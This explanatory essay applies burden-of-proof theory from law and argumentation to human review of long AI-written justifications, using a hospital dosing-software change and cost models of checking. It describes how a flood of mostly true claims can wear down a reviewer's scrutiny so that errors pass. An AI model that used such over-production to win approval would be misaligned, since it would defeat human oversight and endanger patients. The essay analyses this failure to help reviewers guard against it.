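# How AI Systems Can Shift the Burden of Proof onto Human Reviewers

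## What is a burden of proof, and who carries it in a review?

A burden of proof is a rule about who has to establish a disputed claim, and who loses if nobody does. Courts have developed the idea in the most detail, and philosophers and computer scientists who study argument have borrowed it from them. It also applies to ordinary reviews, in which one party asks another to accept a piece of work. Sometimes the party asking is an AI system, which can write a very long case for its own work in minutes, while the person who must approve or reject it reads at a human pace. This difference in speed can change who has to prove what in practice.

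Suppose an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision) has rewritten the part of a hospital's medication-ordering software that turns a doctor's prescription into a dose for the pharmacy. It asks an engineer at the hospital to approve the change and attaches 60 pages of reasons and evidence containing 200 factual claims. Some report test results. Others describe what the old code did, which drugs the change affects or how neighbouring parts of the software behave. Many could be wrong without much harm. A few are decisive claims, meaning that if any one of them is false, the conclusion that the change is safe is no longer supported. The engineer can approve the change by pressing a button, and the old software keeps running until she does.

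The proponent is the party asking for approval, which here is the agent and the people who submit its work. The engineer is the reviewer, and the 60 pages are the justification.

### Who loses when doubt remains

Lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean at least two things, which Justice O'Connor distinguished in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). The burden of persuasion determines which party loses if the evidence is closely balanced. The burden of production determines which party must present evidence at a given point.

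The history of that case shows how the burden of persuasion can decide an outcome almost by itself. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, objected to the education plan a Maryland school district offered him and wanted the district to pay for a private school. After a three-day hearing, an administrative judge called the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the district. A federal court then decided that the district bore the burden. The same administrative judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents.

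The Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on the parents, because they were the ones seeking relief. It relied on the ordinary rule that a plaintiff, who usually wants to change the status quo, bears the risk of failing to prove the case. The rule has exceptions, but it fits the hospital well, because the proponent wants to change software that is already in use. If the engineer has read what she can and still does not know whether the change is safe, the proponent loses and the change stays out. Her freedom to remain unconvinced is an example of Wexler and Effron's point, in *Burden of Proof and Cause of Action*, that every burden on one side is a benefit to the other.

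That benefit may rarely matter in court. The U.S. Supreme Court thought that very few cases like Schaffer would end in a tie, which is plausible after days of testimony. But a reviewer with an hour to read 60 dense pages starts without knowing the answer, and quite possibly still doesn't know it when she finishes. The burden of persuasion should therefore decide a larger share of reviews than of lawsuits, at least if reviewers are honest about what they have not checked.

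The default outcome is what happens if the reviewer does nothing or remains undecided. In court, the party with the burden of proof loses by default if no one presents evidence, as Hay and Spier explain in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*. Software can have a default that doesn't match the official burden. Suppose the hospital's written policy requires the proponent to show that every change is safe, but the release tool installs each change on Friday unless someone objects. If the engineer is undecided, the tool still installs the change, so she carries the burden of persuasion despite the policy.

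Under the US Department of Labor's former "true doubt" rule, people claiming certain injury and illness benefits won whenever the evidence was evenly balanced. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the US Supreme Court treated this as shifting the burden of persuasion to whoever opposed the claim, and struck the rule down. A practical way to tell who carries the burden in a review is likewise to check which side would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced.

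### Getting a hearing

The burden of production is much lighter. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (2009), explain it with a murder trial. The prosecution has to prove a killing and an intent to kill. To have self-defence considered, the defence must first bring some evidence of it, such as a witness who saw the victim threaten the accused with a knife. The prosecution then has to prove that there was no self-defence. If the defence brings no such evidence, the judge decides the issue without the jury. The evidence need not be strong. Some courts have asked only for a "scintilla", others for enough that reasonable people could disagree.

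At the hospital, the burden of production might be a rule that nobody reviews a change without test results and a list of the functions it affects. Prakken and Sartor stress that this burden no longer plays a role in the proceedings once a party has met it. The 60 pages contain far more than the rule requires, but meeting the rule only gets the proponent a review, and the extra length adds nothing as far as this burden is concerned.

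A distinction from philosophy helps explain why a thick file can feel like more than that. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) separates the duty to supply arguments for a claim from the duty to possess sufficient evidence for it. The proponent has supplied many arguments. But an engineer who approves the change is vouching for its safety, so she needs to possess the evidence herself, which takes more than having the file in her inbox.

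### How convincing is convincing enough

The standard of proof is how convincing a case must be to meet the burden of persuasion. It can change while the burden remains on the same side. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), sales representatives sued a food distributor for overtime pay, and the company had to show that they were exempt from overtime rules. The trial court found that the company had not shown this by "clear and convincing evidence". The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the company had to meet only the ordinary civil standard, preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. It sent the case back. One reason courts use this standard by default is that it divides the risk of error about equally between the two sides. A hospital reviewing a proposed change has little reason to want that equal division when wrongly rejecting the change delays an improvement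 and wrongly approving it gives a patient the wrong dose.

*Presumptions in Legal Argumentation* (Macagno and Walton, 2012) describes Carneades, a computer model of argument that defines these standards mathematically. Let $p$ be the weight of the strongest usable argument for a claim and $c$ the weight of the strongest usable argument against it. Preponderance requires $p > c$. Clear and convincing evidence also requires $p > \alpha$ and $p - c > \beta$. Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, requires all of this and $c < \gamma$. The model does not set values for the thresholds $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

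Under these definitions, $c$ is zero if the reviewer offers no counterargument. Any argument of positive weight then satisfies preponderance, and the criminal standard requires no more than the clear-and-convincing one. To meet either of those two stricter standards, the proponent only has to reach a fixed minimum weight. So even a demanding standard becomes much easier to meet when nobody has time to construct the case against.

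The number of arguments, on the other hand, makes no difference in this model, because only the strongest argument on each side counts. That may be too strict. Prakken and Sartor observe that a party's position intuitively gets stronger with each further witness who supports the same claim, and they point to a way of modelling this. But 200 claims from one agent are not like the testimony of 200 witnesses, because if the agent has misunderstood how the software stores a patient's weight, dozens of its claims may contain the same mistake.

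### Taking something as true for now

A presumption is a claim that people treat as true until someone gives sufficient reason against it. Macagno and Walton take an example from Dutch law. A man who demands compensation for damage to his bicycle has to prove that the bicycle is his. If he shows that he possesses it, the court may presume that he owns it unless there is evidence to the contrary.

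People disagree about how much the other side must then do. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, the party facing a presumption must produce evidence to rebut it, but the burden of persuasion stays with whoever had it originally. Macagno and Walton follow a broader theory in which a presumption can also shift the burden of persuasion.

The difference would matter at the hospital. Suppose the engineers presume that a change leaves existing functions intact if the automated tests pass, and the reviewer discovers that none of the tests covers infants. On the narrower reading, she has done enough, and the proponent must now persuade her that the existing functions still work for infants. On the broader reading, she would have to show that the change gets infants' doses wrong, which is much more work.

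### The pressure to answer

The tactical burden, which no law assigns, is the practical pressure to answer what the other side has just put forward or else probably lose. *Burdens of proof and presumptions* (Prakken and Sartor, 2018) places it on whoever would probably lose on this point if the proceedings stopped now.

In their murder trial, the tactical burden shifts at every step. Once the prosecution has proved killing and intent, the defence will lose unless it responds, so it calls the witness who saw the knife. Now the prosecution risks losing, so it finds a second witness, who testifies that the accused had time to run away. The defence replies that this second witness is a friend of the victim. The tactical burden can shift any number of times, but the burden of persuasion stays with the prosecution throughout. The prosecution therefore has to convince the court, while the defence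 only has to leave it in doubt.

Something similar happens if the engineer asks how the new code handles a patient whose weight is missing from the record. The agent replies within a minute with four pages, and her question looks settled unless she finds something wrong in them.

The comparison with a trial is imperfect. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) records a controversy over how far legal methods for assigning burdens apply to argument outside court. A judge can rely on an opposing party to look for weak points, but the engineer usually has nobody to do this for her. She has to build the case against the change and then judge between that case and the proponent's, so the tactical burden falls on the person who is supposed to decide. Her risk also differs from a litigant's, because a change she doubts may go into use under her name.

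### "You cannot show it is wrong"

When nobody has answered a justification, people may infer that it is right because no one has shown that it is wrong. Philosophers call this the argument from ignorance. John Locke described a version of it in 1690. *Argument From Ignorance*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation from the French research laboratory ICAR, presents Locke's version as a dialogue. One speaker offers a proof. The other does not accept that it proves anything but admits that she has no better argument, so the first speaker tells her that she must accept his. Locke replied that the first speaker is not right just because she doesn't know a better argument.

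Leibniz was milder, and thought the argument sound where there is a presumption, so that it is reasonable to hold an opinion until someone proves the contrary. The dictionary entry adds a practical case in which someone makes a proposal at a meeting, invites objections, hears none and treats the proposal as adopted. That is hard to fault when the group has to decide something and everybody has understood the proposal. But if the proposal is 60 pages long, people may be silent only because they haven't finished reading it.

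The reverse inference is no better. Tuzet (2015) gives the example of someone who concludes that silicone breast implants are unsafe because there is no scientific proof that they are safe. As it stands, this is a fallacy, and the engineer would commit it too if she wrote that the change is dangerous because the proponent has not proved it safe. She doesn't need to write that, because withholding approval commits her only to the view that the proponent has not yet shown enough.

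Still, a failure to find evidence can be informative, depending on how good the search was. In *Burden of Proof*, Walton (1988) imagines a thorough FBI investigation that finds no evidence that a man named Bob is a Soviet spy. The investigators may reasonably conclude, for now, that he is not one. Suppose a careful check of a hospital's software would catch a dosing error nine times in ten, a skim would catch it one time in twenty, and neither ever raises a false alarm. A clean result from the careful check cuts the odds of an error to a tenth of what they were, while a clean result from the skim cuts them only to 95 percent. In both cases, the reviewer would record that they found no problems.

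When the search has not settled the matter, the burden of proof decides which side may argue from ignorance. Walton's example is a woman who claims compensation from a dry cleaner for a lost dress. She has lost her receipt, and the cleaner's books contain no record of the dress. The judge rules that the cleaner owes her nothing because she cannot prove that he received it. Walton considers this argument from ignorance reasonable because the customer had the burden of proving delivery. It would have been fallacious for her to argue that she must have delivered the dress because the cleaner could not prove that she hadn't. The evidence is equally thin on both sides, so the first argument is reasonable and the second fallacious only because of where the burden lies.

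In the hospital example, the engineer is in the same position as the cleaner. She can legitimately argue, "You have not shown that it is safe, so I will not approve it." The proponent is not entitled to the customer's argument, "You have not found anything wrong, so you should approve it."

### The thesis

A long justification can make the illegitimate argument succeed anyway. The thesis to test is that the burden of persuasion formally stays with the proponent, but the length of the justification shifts the tactical burden to the reviewer and makes it harder to meet. A justification with two hundred claims stands unless the engineer objects to one of them. To object, she has to find a claim that fails. The time and skill needed to check the justification tend to grow with its length, while pressing the button to approve it takes no longer than before.

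Formally, the engineer can refuse just by saying "I'm not persuaded." Walton recalls a warning from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, who compared people who forget that the burden lies with their opponent to soldiers who could have held their fort but marched out and lost in the open field. An engineer who sets out to refute 60 pages makes this mistake. But colleagues generally expect reasons for a refusal, and rejecting 60 pages of reasons without giving any can look stubborn or lazy. Whether reviewers in fact give way to this pressure, and whether extra length makes them more likely to approve, are empirical questions.

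Over-production means supplying so much material that the relevant part is hard to find, whether or not anyone means to hide it. The hospital's managers may have told the agent to document everything, and all 200 claims may be true. The engineer would still face the same pressure, because she cannot tell a sound justification of that length from an unsound one until she has checked it.

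## When does giving reasons oblige the other side to answer?

An engineer who receives 60 pages of reasons may feel obliged to reply. People who study argument have disagreed since the nineteenth century about when one person's reasons create such a duty for another. They also disagree about whether she would have to give a counterargument or could just explain what bothers her.

### Holding the ground

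Whately gave the classic definition of presumption, which favours a claim because it already occupies the ground. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, quote him as denying that presumption means "a preponderance of probability" in the claim's favour. His examples include the innocence of the accused and every existing institution. On this view, the old dosing software has the presumption in its favour because it is already in use, and reasons for replacing it call for an answer only once they are strong enough to overcome that presumption.

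Whately allowed one presumption to cancel another, though. Someone who wants to abolish a restriction faces the presumption against change, but can reply that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders should prove it necessary. The proponent at the hospital could argue similarly if the old code has known faults. Whately also thought that people should presume in favour of the most eminent experts in a field, but that experts' bias towards whatever makes them look superior to the uninitiated often offsets this presumption. He offered little beyond common sense for deciding which presumption wins, so both sides of a review can claim that the presumption favours them.

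Alfred Sidgwick objected in 1884 that ordinary argument has no authority to enforce the burden of proof. If someone who should prove a claim doesn't, the only penalty is that the claim remains untested and an inquiring audience remains unconvinced. That penalty is fairly weak in conversation, but it is enough for the engineer in a review, as long as the old software keeps running while she is unconvinced.

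### The stolen rake

In his book *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin built a simple formal game of argument. Walton (2011) explains in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* that Hamblin replaced burden of proof with "initiative", roughly, who has the upper hand. Two players take turns, and a public record shows what each is committed to. When one asks "Why A?", the other must assert A again, say that he is not committed to A, or give a reason by offering a premise B together with the claim that B implies A.

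Walton tests an extended version of the game on a seven-move quarrel. Alfred has accused Bob of stealing Kathy's rake, and Dana maintains that Bob did not.

Dana first asks why anyone should believe the accusation. Alfred has to respond, and says that Bob took the rake from Kathy's yard. Dana asks why again, so Alfred has to give another reason, and says that Mary saw Bob take it. Alfred now seems to be winning, so Dana has to respond, and she points out that Mary has lied in the past. Alfred could answer that old lies don't show she is lying now, or ask for proof that she ever lied. Instead, on the sixth move, he asks Dana to prove that Bob did *not* steal the rake. Dana replies that Bob has a bill of sale for it. Bob can't have stolen a rake he owns, so the accusation fails unless Alfred can discredit the bill of sale.

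Alfred's sixth move is a version of "You cannot show it is wrong", and it fails because Dana has a very good answer, the bill of sale. Without it, Dana would have been in some difficulty, because Dana had claimed outright that Bob was innocent. Someone who only doubted the accusation would have been safer, because Hamblin's rules let her reply that she is not committed to Bob's innocence. Hamblin also considered a stricter rule, under which a player may ask "Why A?" only if the other player is committed to A and the asker is not. Under that rule, the agent could not ask the engineer to prove that the change is dangerous unless she had said that it was.

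### Premises that slip through

Most premises in a long argument go unchallenged. In work from the early 1990s, which Godden and Walton summarise, Walton treated presumption as a move in a dialogue. A speaker introduces a proposition, either openly or as an unstated step in an argument, and the listener can reject it. If she lets it pass, both of them are committed to it, and she then needs a good reason to reject it, such as new evidence or unusual circumstances.

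This is a sensible way to keep a conversation moving, but it works badly for a justification with 200 claims. The engineer's chance to reject each claim comes when she reads it. If she skims a page, she lets its claims pass without considering them, and would then need evidence to reopen any of them.

Godden and Walton point out that this model rewards such behaviour. A speaker has to defend a premise she asserts but not one she assumes, though the listener can drop an assumption as soon as it weakens his case. A presumption needs no more defence than an assumption and is as useful as an assertion, so the best strategy is to presume as many premises as possible. They add that an astute opponent should refuse all presumptions for this reason alone. They mean this as a criticism of the model and have no data on how people behave, but it describes well what over-production could achieve, even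 by accident.

In their own account, a claim becomes a presumption when the facts trigger a rule that makes it one. The presumption then shifts the *local* burden, the one attached to that claim, but leaves the burden for the case as a whole where it was. Who has to bring evidence depends on what the objector attacks. An example is the hospital's presumption that existing functions still work if the automated tests pass.

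| What the engineer challenges | What she might say | Who must bring evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The triggering facts | "Did the final version pass the tests?" | The proponent |
| The basis of the rule | "Why should passing these tests count for so much?" | The proponent |
| The application to this case | "None of the tests covers infants." | The engineer |
| The presumed fact | "The old code rounded this dose down, and the new code rounds it up." | The engineer |

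As under Rule 301, showing that the tests leave out infants defeats the presumption, but it does not disprove the claim behind it. The tests keep whatever weight they have as evidence. However, the engineer has to know what the tests cover to raise this objection.

### Calculating who must speak next

Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have made these ideas precise enough for a computer to apply. In Gordon and Walton's model, a dialogue has an opening, an argumentation stage and a closing. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* uses this model to define the overall burden as a triple $(P, T, S)$, where $P$ is the set of participants, $T$ is the thesis that a participant must prove or cast doubt on, and $S$ is the standard of proof. The parties settle all three at the opening, and at the closing the triple determines who has won. Local burdens belong to single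 moves during the argumentation stage and can pass back and forth.

Prakken and Sartor's model focuses on which arguments survive. It relies on defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion holds only until an exception or a stronger counterargument turns up. For example, if Tweety is a bird, then presumably Tweety flies, unless Tweety is a penguin. Walton explains that proving a conclusion in such a logic means giving arguments for it, considering all the possible arguments against it, and defeating them. Anyone can then work out which of the arguments made so far survive and see who has the tactical burden.

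That calculation can include only counterarguments that somebody has thought of. If the engineer has had time to read only ten pages, it omits the objections she might have raised to the other fifty, so all the proponent's arguments on those pages count as unrefuted.

These models mostly deal with disputes about what is true, whereas approving a change is a decision about what to do. Godden and Wells (2022) recall Walton's 2009 remark that nobody seemed to have seriously investigated how burdens of proof should work in deliberation. The usual answer is that a deliberation becomes a persuasion dialogue once someone has made a proposal and another participant asks for its justification. That seems right for the hospital, where the agent has already made its proposal when the engineer first hears of it.

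### Is asking a question enough?

Many everyday arguments follow standard patterns, such as the appeal to an expert. *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998) counts about thirty such patterns in Walton's catalogue, each with its own list of critical questions. An argument that fits one of them is meant to give sufficient grounds for shifting the burden to the other side. Theorists disagree about what it takes to shift it back. Merely asking a critical question may oblige the proponent to answer or lose the argument, or the argument may stand until the questioner backs her question with evidence. Walton and Godden discuss both views in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*.

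The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore gave an example in which A wants M to invest in A's property and B is against it. In a later extension of the example, A cites an expert town planner who says that property values in the area will rise, and B replies that the planner is A's brother-in-law. This is evidence of bias, so A has to respond whether or not a question alone would oblige him to, and he says that many other experts agree. Suppose B had only asked, "Is your planner unbiased?" If asking is enough, A must vouch for the planner or stop relying on him. If B needs evidence, M can go on trusting the planner until B finds out about the family connection.

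The best reason to demand evidence from the person asking is that asking questions takes little effort. A reviewer who dislikes a change could block it forever by asking one question after another without any grounds for doubt. But the person asking often has no access to the evidence she would need. For example, B may have no way to look into the planner's family, while A knows who his brother-in-law is.

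Suppose the engineer asks, "How was this tested?" If asking is enough, the proponent has to describe the tests, and until then she can set aside every conclusion that depends on them. If she needs evidence, she first has to show that something may be wrong with the testing, perhaps by finding a function that no test reaches. To do that she would have to study the tests, which she was asking the proponent to describe, so it is wrong to require evidence for this question.

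Asking the reviewer to justify her question is more reasonable for some questions than for others. If she asks whether somebody tampered with the test results, and has no reason to suspect it, the proponent could fairly ask her for one. Carneades, the computer model that defines standards of proof, handles both kinds of question by sorting premises into types. Some premises hold until someone questions them, and then need support. Exceptions count against an argument only when someone has shown that they apply. "The tests exercised the changed code" is a premise of the first type, and "somebody falsified the results" is an exception. People can still argue about which type a premise belongs to, but I see no good case for treating every critical question alike.

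Even the more generous rule gives the engineer only brief relief, because the agent can answer almost as quickly as she can ask.

### What a critic owes

In *Presumptions, burdens of proof, and explanations*, Bodlović (2020) reports Jan Albert van Laar and Erik Krabbe's view that a critic may owe an explanation of her position, especially if she rejects something that everyone had taken for granted. This is a lighter duty than producing a counterargument. The explanation serves as strategic advice by telling the other side what kind of argument might persuade her, and it does not have to convince anybody. In Bodlović's example, Steve rejects the claim that the Earth is round and explains that the government fabricated the evidence. Diane doesn't believe him, but she now knows what she has to argue against.

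This seems fair to ask of the engineer. She might write, "I can't tell what happens when a patient's weight is missing, and I would need to see a test of that." She can say this without showing that anything is wrong or reading all 60 pages, and the proponent then knows what to do next.

Bodlović thinks explanations do less good when people have to act soon and don't know the facts. Mark and Alice want to go to a party unless John, whom they detest, will be there. John is about as likely to come as not, their train is leaving, and they agree that meeting him would be worse than missing the party. So they should presume he is coming and stay at home. If Alice says she read in tea leaves that John won't be there, she has explained why she wants to go. But Mark doesn't believe in tea leaves, so they will stay at home anyway, and they will have lost time they could have spent phoning John.

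At the hospital, the cautious presumption is that the old software should stay. The agent is challenging that presumption, so it is the proponent, as Alice was. It cannot persuade the engineer with reasons she has no way of assessing, even if it offers them sincerely. Such reasons leave the default in place and take up time she could have spent on a test.

### Equal or unequal burdens

Frans van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser hold that when two people defend contradictory positions, each has a burden of proof for his own and must support it if challenged. This applies to the engineer only if she takes a position. Walton separates a dispute, in which each side has a thesis to prove, from a weaker difference of opinion, in which one side only doubts and the other has the entire burden of proof. An engineer who only withholds approval is doubting, so she has no burden of proof.

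Others think burdens should often be unequal even when both sides take positions. The slogan "she who asserts must prove" is less helpful here than it sounds. Bodlović finds three readings of it that would put the burden on only one side: whoever spoke first, whoever challenges accepted views or practices, or whoever makes the positive claim. At the hospital, all three would put the burden on the proponent.

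Two further principles assign the burden according to the people involved. One gives it to whoever has better access to the evidence. If David and Luke disagree about who bought the last round of drinks, and Luke has the receipt, Luke should produce it. The other gives it to whoever is less biased. If Luke is selling David a car, Luke knows more about the car but wants to sell it, so David should investigate for himself. The two principles conflict for the proponent, who has the test records, like Luke with his receipt, and wants approval, like Luke with his car.

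The conflict is smaller than it looks. A buyer who has to investigate for himself can still walk away if he is unsure, and Aijaz and colleagues say he should. Similarly, a reviewer may have good reason to run her own tests, since the proponent chose the ones in the file, but that doesn't oblige her to approve the change if she has no time to run them.

Aijaz and colleagues respond to Tim Dare and Justine Kingsbury, who argue that legitimate unequal burdens are much rarer than people suppose. Aijaz and colleagues think this is true of the evidence a person needs to *possess*. Someone who only wants to know the truth should demand as much evidence for a claim as for its denial. The demands become unequal when one mistake is worse than the other. A man deciding whether to climb a ladder needs good evidence that it is safe, but he can stay on the ground without any evidence that it is unsafe.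 A driver who is running late and reaches a fork in the road needs equal evidence for each direction, because going left by mistake is as bad as going right by mistake.

The duty to *provide* arguments is unequal far more often, because nobody has time to look everywhere. Someone who claims to have achieved cold fusion should give evidence before others spend time refuting him. Taxpayers have to document their income because they already have the records, and reconstructing them would waste the tax office's time. People who propose software changes have much the same duty.

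The need to save time can also work against a reviewer. Once the driver has found good evidence that his appointment is to the left, a passenger who thinks it is to the right should explain why they ought to reconsider. Receiving 60 pages of evidence does not by itself oblige the engineer to answer in the same way, though a proponent might say it does. Aijaz and colleagues doubt that a slight advantage in the evidence shifts the burden at all. They think it shifts only when the support meets the standard for what to believe or do, and the engineer can't tell whether the 60 pages meet that standard until she has checked the parts that matter.

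### Doubts about the whole idea

Some writers distrust talk of burdens altogether. Richard Gaskins's *Burdens of Proof in Modern Discourse* (1992) describes an argument he saw spreading in public life: "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong." According to *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, Gaskins sees the burden of proof as a shadowy device that skilful advocates use to direct arguments from ignorance at each other. He traces how the US Supreme Court under Earl Warren creatively shifted burdens to bring about social change.

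Ronald Allen replied in 1994 that courts have to decide cases without certain knowledge, so arguing from ignorance is legitimate there. Burdens of proof organise the presentation of evidence, and the standards are precise and known to everyone before the trial. This is a good defence of courts, but it applies to a review only if the review has similar rules. A team that has never said how convincing a case for a change must be is closer to what Gaskins describes. On such a team, whoever writes more or sounds more certain can in practice decide who has to prove what.

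The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford raised a different objection in 2007. They accept that a discussion can have an overall burden of proof, but they accuse argumentation theorists of a "hasty transference" of legal ideas to everyday talk, and they doubt that each claim needs its own burden. In their view, a speaker who leaves a claim unsupported risks failing to persuade but has no further obligation. Walton calls their doubt legitimate. People who want to persuade already have a reason to support their claims, even if no rule requires it.

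Their approach relies mainly on degrees of belief. Suppose the engineer asks about missing weights. If the change is sound, the agent sends a satisfactory-looking answer 99 times in 100. If it is unsound, the agent still does so 90 times in 100, because it writes fluently about anything. Such an answer should therefore multiply her odds that the change is sound by only $0.99/0.90 = 1.1$. If no such answer comes, she should multiply them by $0.01/0.10 = 0.1$. She can work this out without asking whose turn it is, and it explains why an answer may satisfy the rules of a dialogue while giving her almost no reason to change her mind.

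The reviewer's beliefs alone do not determine what she should do, though. She still needs to know how confident she must be before approving, and what happens if she falls short. Those questions concern the overall burden of proof, which Hahn and Oaksford keep. Reviewers should welcome their criticism, which most weakens the idea that every unanswered paragraph creates a separate obligation to respond.

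### The missing price

Most of these theories assume that whoever ought to answer is able to. Alfred and Dana exchange single sentences, and neither runs out of time. Theorists who do consider the effort involved usually want to protect the speaker from too many questions. In Walton's version of Hamblin's game, speakers don't have to support common knowledge, such as the fact that Los Angeles is in California. Courts similarly don't make the parties prove every assumption, because even the simplest case might then take years. Protection for a listener who faces too many reasons is much harder to find. The closest is Godden and Walton's advice, in a footnote, to refuse all presumptions.

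Aijaz and colleagues come closest to measuring the burden of answering. They treat the weight of a duty to provide arguments as the effort it takes to fulfil it, which can depend on how strict the standard is, how pressing the duty is, and how easily a reasonably well-informed person could meet the standard. The agent's burden is very light by this measure, since it can write another page of support in seconds. The engineer's burden would be heavy if she had to produce a counterargument. But the measure doesn't count the hours she spends reading before she knows whether there is anything to answer.

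## Why does a longer justification make disagreement cost more?

Debaters can face a problem similar to that of an engineer who must read for hours before she can object. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott named the debating style of the creationist Duane Gish the "Gish gallop." In *Debates and the Globetrotters* (1994), Scott describes speakers who talk for 45 minutes or an hour and raise far more points than anyone could answer in the time left. In one of her examples, a speaker says in a single sentence that the biologist Stephen Jay Gould said the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. An opponent has to explain that Gould was discussing how fast species change, not whether they change, and then that a famous scientist's word doesn't settle the question. If the opponent answers only a few such points, the audience still wonders about the others.

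The points can all be true. In 2023, NCSE, the science education organisation Scott used to direct, reported her explanation that the flood of information may be "accurate or not", as long as the opponent cannot refute it in time. This applies to the hospital case, where all 200 of the agent's claims may be true.

Scott was advising scientists to turn down such debates, and she drew on experience rather than measurements. Her remedies still help show how the gallop works, because they keep the number of open points close to what the other side can answer. On the radio, she could interrupt Gish and question one point before he reached the next. For formal debates, she recommended one narrow topic at a time, with ten minutes for one side, five for the reply and two for a follow-up.

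### What another page costs

Gish needed an hour to deliver an hour of claims, but an AI agent hardly has this limit. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's launch page for one of the strongest public models, lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. A 500-word page is roughly 700 tokens, so one page costs about three cents and 60 pages cost less than two dollars. The reasoning a model does before it writes would add to the bill. But if an engineer costs the hospital $75 an hour, two dollars buys about a minute and a half of her time.

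Checking can cost more than writing even when a machine does both. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, had seven AI models write false news articles and estimated what it cost another AI with web search to check them. An article cost 1.45 cents on average to write and about 18 cents to check, or 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 to 169 depending on which model wrote the article, almost entirely because writing costs varied. Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model was the author, so cheaper writing did not make checking cheaper. The articles were deliberate fabrications about public affairs, so the ratios don't carry over to an honest account of a software change.

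The effort of writing also used to help readers judge a document. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that it served as a rough filter on scientific papers, because a plausible paper took expertise, labour and time. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) makes a similar point about polished prose, figures and citations, which become weaker signs of reliability as they become easier to produce. Sixty pages from a human colleague would suggest weeks of thought about the change, but an agent may write that much only because somebody told it to be thorough.

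### When checking pays

A simple model illustrates how this affects a reviewer who considers only her own time. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted it to real reviewers.

Let $q$ be the chance that the work is wrong and $s$ the chance that a check finds the error if there is one. Let $L$ be the reviewer's loss if she approves wrong work, $D$ the cost to her of defending a refusal, and $C$ the checking cost, all in hours of her time. If she approves without checking, she expects to lose $qL$. If she checks, she spends $C$, but with probability $qs$ she finds an error and pays $D$ instead of $L$. So she checks only if

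$$q \times s \times (L - D) > C.$$

At six minutes per claim, the engineer would need 20 hours to check all 200 claims. She has two hours, so she checks 20 claims at random. If the file contains a single decisive error, she finds it 10 percent of the time. Suppose one change in ten is wrong and $L - D$ is 50 hours. Then checking saves her $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 50 = 0.5$ hours on average but takes two, so she does better to approve the change unread.

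More time would not help, since each further hour of checking saves her only 15 minutes. With one decisive error, checking is worthwhile only if the whole file would take less than $q(L - D)$ to check. Here that limit is five hours, or 50 claims. Suppose the agent had sent 40 claims, one of them decisively wrong. Two hours of checking would then catch the error half the time and save her 2.5 hours, so she would check. If the agent adds 160 true claims, she stops checking, even though the change to the software is just as dangerous as before.

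Checking is worthwhile when a file has many errors. If ten of the 200 claims are wrong and any one of those errors would defeat the conclusion, two hours of checking has about a 66 percent chance of finding at least one. This saves the reviewer 3.3 hours on average, more than the two hours she spends checking. She therefore has the least incentive to check when a file is almost entirely correct.

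She could also refuse without reading. Suppose $L$ is 60 hours and $D$ is 10. She would lose six hours on average by approving unread but spend ten defending a refusal, so she approves. If a refusal took only five hours to defend, she would refuse instead. That would protect patients, but nine of every ten changes she refused would be sound. The rule that the proponent loses when doubt remains does little for a reviewer who has to spend ten hours defending a refusal.

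The hospital's interests are different from hers. For the hospital, the two-hour check is worth making if a wrong approval is worse than a refusal by at least 200 hours of staff time, and an overdose in a child would surely be far worse than that. By the same calculation, the hospital should want her to spend the full 20 hours. Many engineers would care about the child too, and for them $L$ is much higher than 60 hours. The model describes the pressure on a reviewer, and a conscientious reviewer may resist that pressure for as long as she has the time.

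### What a clean check is worth

Suppose she spends the two hours anyway and finds nothing wrong. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out how much she has learned. If a document has $n$ claims, $f$ of them false, and she checks $b$ at random, the chance that she misses every false claim is

$$\frac{\binom{n-f}{b}}{\binom{n}{b}}.$$

Suppose half of all documents are sound, each unsound one contains two false claims, and the reviewer checks five claims per document. When documents have ten claims, an unsound one passes 22 percent of the time, and a document that passes has an 82 percent chance of being sound. When documents have 80 claims, an unsound one passes 88 percent of the time, and a document that passes has a 53 percent chance of being sound, barely more than the 50 percent before the check. The share of all documents that pass also rises from 61 to 94 percent,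 which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement in quality. To be 80 percent sure that a document that passes is sound, the reviewer has to check five claims out of ten, but 40 out of 80.

With the hospital's numbers, a clean two-hour check lowers the chance that the change is wrong from 10 percent to 9.1 percent.

Bańka and Chudziak also ran simulations on public datasets of claims labeled by whether the evidence supports them. The results matched the formula, but this was almost guaranteed because the simulated reviewer picked claims at random and read off the correct label. Real errors often come in clusters, and a real reviewer chooses where to look. An experienced engineer would probably start with the doses for infants. If she found the decisive error this way 40 percent of the time, the review would be just worth her two hours.

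The effect also depends on errors staying rare as the document grows. When Bańka and Chudziak made one claim in five false at every length, the chance that a passing document was sound fell only from 82 to 76 percent as documents grew. Length does the most harm when a document has a few mistakes among many true statements, and an increasingly capable agent is likely to produce such documents.

### Why the hours add up

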